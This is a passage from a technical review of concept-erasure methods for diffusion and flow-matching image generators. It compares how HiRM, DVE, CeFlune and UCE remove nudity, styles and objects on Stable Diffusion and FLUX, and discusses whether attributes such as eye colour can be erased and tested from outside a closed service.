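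Several models use the same CLIP encoder, so a developer can train the edited version once and put it into FLUX, but the effect is much weaker there. On the I2P prompts for unsafe content, HiRM reduced the share of images with nudity by 95% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 (from 17.8% to 1.0%), but by only 28% in FLUX (from 4.5% to 3.2%). FLUX's T5 encoder still passes on the full prompt, which probably explains most of the difference. On Stable Diffusion 3, the CeFlune paper found that HiRM had almost no effect. The target was absent from 35.2% of images, compared with 31.4% for the original model.

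HiRM is more useful when combined with a method that changes the denoising network, such as ESD. With prompts optimised to produce nudity, 41% of FLUX's images contained it after ESD alone and 13% after ESD and HiRM together. The score for how well images matched ordinary captions hardly changed. Removing an attribute may also require both kinds of method.

### Correcting the velocity during generation

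Differential Vector Erasure (DVE) leaves all the weights unchanged and corrects the velocity at each step. The developer supplies a target phrase and an anchor, such as "blue eyes" and "brown eyes". With velocities reversed so that they point from noise to picture, the method calculates

Δv = v_anchor − v_target

It then projects the velocity for the user's prompt onto this direction. If the projection s is below a threshold τ, the method adds γ(τ − s) times the unit-length direction. Moon and colleagues use a latent direction in a GAN similarly, but this method repeats the correction at every step without training the generator to make it.

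Suppose the direction from blue to brown is (1, 0), the user's velocity is (−2, 1) and the threshold is −0.5. The projection is −2, so with γ = 1 the method adds 1.5 to the first number and gets (−0.5, 1). With γ = 3, the value used in the main experiments, it adds 4.5 and gets (2.5, 1), which points clearly towards brown.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues reduced recognition of the 12 objects on FLUX to 3.3%, while accuracy on the other objects fell only from 88.3% to 86.3%. With the same settings, they reduced the number of exposed body parts in images from the I2P prompts by 76% on FLUX and by 72% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. This is better evidence of transfer than most methods have, though both models use flow matching.

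The main experiments used a threshold of −15, which could be too low for eye colour. In a 512-pixel portrait, the two irises cover about 14 positions in FLUX's compressed grid, each holding 16 numbers. If Δv were confined to those 224 numbers, the projection would rarely fall below about −20, even if the velocity there pointed directly towards blue. In practice it would usually be much closer to zero, and the method would make no correction. A threshold of zero would avoid this. In the nudity tests, that setting removed more of the target, but image quality fell and images matched ordinary captions less well.

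DVE also triples the generation time, from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds per picture. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps cuts this to 8.6 seconds and still removes most of the nudity, but a fine detail such as eye colour may not form until later steps.

### Why the FLUX results disagree

Two of the papers measured nudity on the same version of FLUX with prompts from I2P. Lee, Kim and Hwang counted images with nudity. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues counted exposed body parts and took most of their comparison figures from the EraseAnything paper. The table gives the reductions calculated from both papers' results.

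| Method | Fewer images with nudity (Lee, Kim and Hwang) | Fewer exposed body parts (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | 59% | 43% |
| EraseAnything | 41% | 67% |
| ESD | 35% | 16% |
| HiRM | 28% | – |
| UCE | 27% | 71% |
| Minimalist Concept Erasure | – | 40% |
| DVE | – | 76% |

UCE was among the weakest methods in one study and nearly the strongest in the other. Counting body parts instead of images can't easily explain such a large difference. In the first study, ordinary pictures still matched their captions as well as before, while in the second the match became much worse and FID rose from 21.3 to 30.7. The two groups seem to have applied UCE edits of very different strength. A result for "UCE on FLUX" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says which layers changed and by how much.

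### CeFlune on five models

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the November 2026 test of CeFlune on five models. CeFlune works on both U-Nets and transformers because it operates on linear layers, which both contain. It records how strongly each layer responds during generation, once with the target prompt and once with an empty one. If a layer's two response curves don't rise and fall together, CeFlune treats the layer as belonging to the target, and it further trains only those layers. When the target was parachutes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, it chose six layers containing about 1% of the model's weights.

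As mentioned earlier, the target was absent from an average of 96.8% of images for versions 1.4 and 3, 93.2% for FLUX, 76.8% for version 2 and 74.6% for Stable Diffusion XL. Size doesn't predict this order, since FLUX is about 14 times as large as version 1.4 but scored less than 4 points lower. The change to transformers and flow matching doesn't explain the two low scores either, because both came from U-Nets.

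Part of the gap may come from the training settings, which may suit some models better than others. Every model received 600 training updates at the same learning rate, and only the strength of the push away from the target varied, following each model's default guidance scale. On version 1.4, changing the weights of the individual losses by up to a factor of four produced averages from 90.1% to 98.5%. The researchers didn't report similar tests on version 2 or XL, where tuning might have helped.

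CeFlune may also have chosen the wrong layers in those two models. When the researchers instead trained randomly chosen layers of version 1.4 with about the same number of weights, the average fell to 74.5%, close to the scores for version 2 and XL. The similarity could be a coincidence, but repeating the random test on XL would show whether CeFlune's choice of layers helps there.

The prompts, written by ChatGPT, favoured version 1.4 because the researchers kept only those for which it drew the target in all five trial images. Before any removal, version 1.4 showed the target in 86% of test images and version 3 in 69%, so the two versions reached equal final scores from different starting points. FLUX may have had an advantage in the style tests, because a model that rarely draws a style will appear to have forgotten it. In the tests by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, a classifier listed Van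 Gogh among its five best guesses for only 22% of the images that unaltered FLUX made when prompted for his style.

### What this means for attributes

The six targets in the CeFlune comparison were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench, chosen because earlier studies had used them. The paper's definition of a concept includes visual attributes, but none of its measured tests removes a hairstyle, eye colour or glasses. The main tests of EraseAnything, Minimalist Concept Erasure, HiRM, DVE and double projections don't remove these attributes either.

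Nudity comes closest to an attribute such as eye colour, because a person can be dressed or undressed while the face and background stay the same. CeFlune did well on nudity, with none detected in 94% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 91% from version 3. But clothing covers much more of a picture than an iris does. Removing blue eyes would also require the model to keep several similar alternatives, such as green eyes, while replacing nudity with clothes does not.

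The effect on similar concepts is also less certain on newer models. After CeFlune removed Van Gogh's style from version 1.4, the share of images that failed to show other requested painters' styles rose from 6% to 23%. The paper has no matching figures for version 3 or FLUX. For eye colour, the equivalent test would count how often prompts for green, brown and hazel eyes still produce those colours.

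T5 might make attributes easier to separate. If it encodes "blue eyes" and "blue dress" more distinctly, an erasure method has a more specific target. T5 could also make removal harder if it links more indirect descriptions to blue eyes. A useful first experiment would be to remove "blue eyes" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3 with the same method, then test prompts that use the phrase and prompts that describe blue eyes without it.

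### Testing generators whose weights are private

Outsiders can't run most of these experiments on a commercial generator available only through a website or app, and they usually have no copy of the model from before the removal. They can still send many prompts and count the images that show the attribute. If 300 portraits from a varied set of prompts contain no blue eyes, the rate for similar prompts is probably below 1%.

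Such a count can't show why the eyes aren't blue. The provider may have changed the model, rewritten the prompt as GrOCE does, or filtered out finished pictures with blue eyes. Prompts that never mention eyes can help distinguish these explanations. If "blue eyes" always gives brown eyes but "a Swedish violinist" often has blue ones, the provider has probably changed how the system handles the phrase, not what the model draws by default. If neither prompt gives blue eyes, the model itself may have changed, though an output filter could have the same effect.

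Outsiders can also check for side effects by asking for green eyes, blue dresses and close-up portraits, and by uploading a photograph of a blue-eyed person if the service edits images. They should record the date and model version, because the provider can change the system without notice. If the provider still offers an older version, comparing the two would be the best substitute for the missing original.
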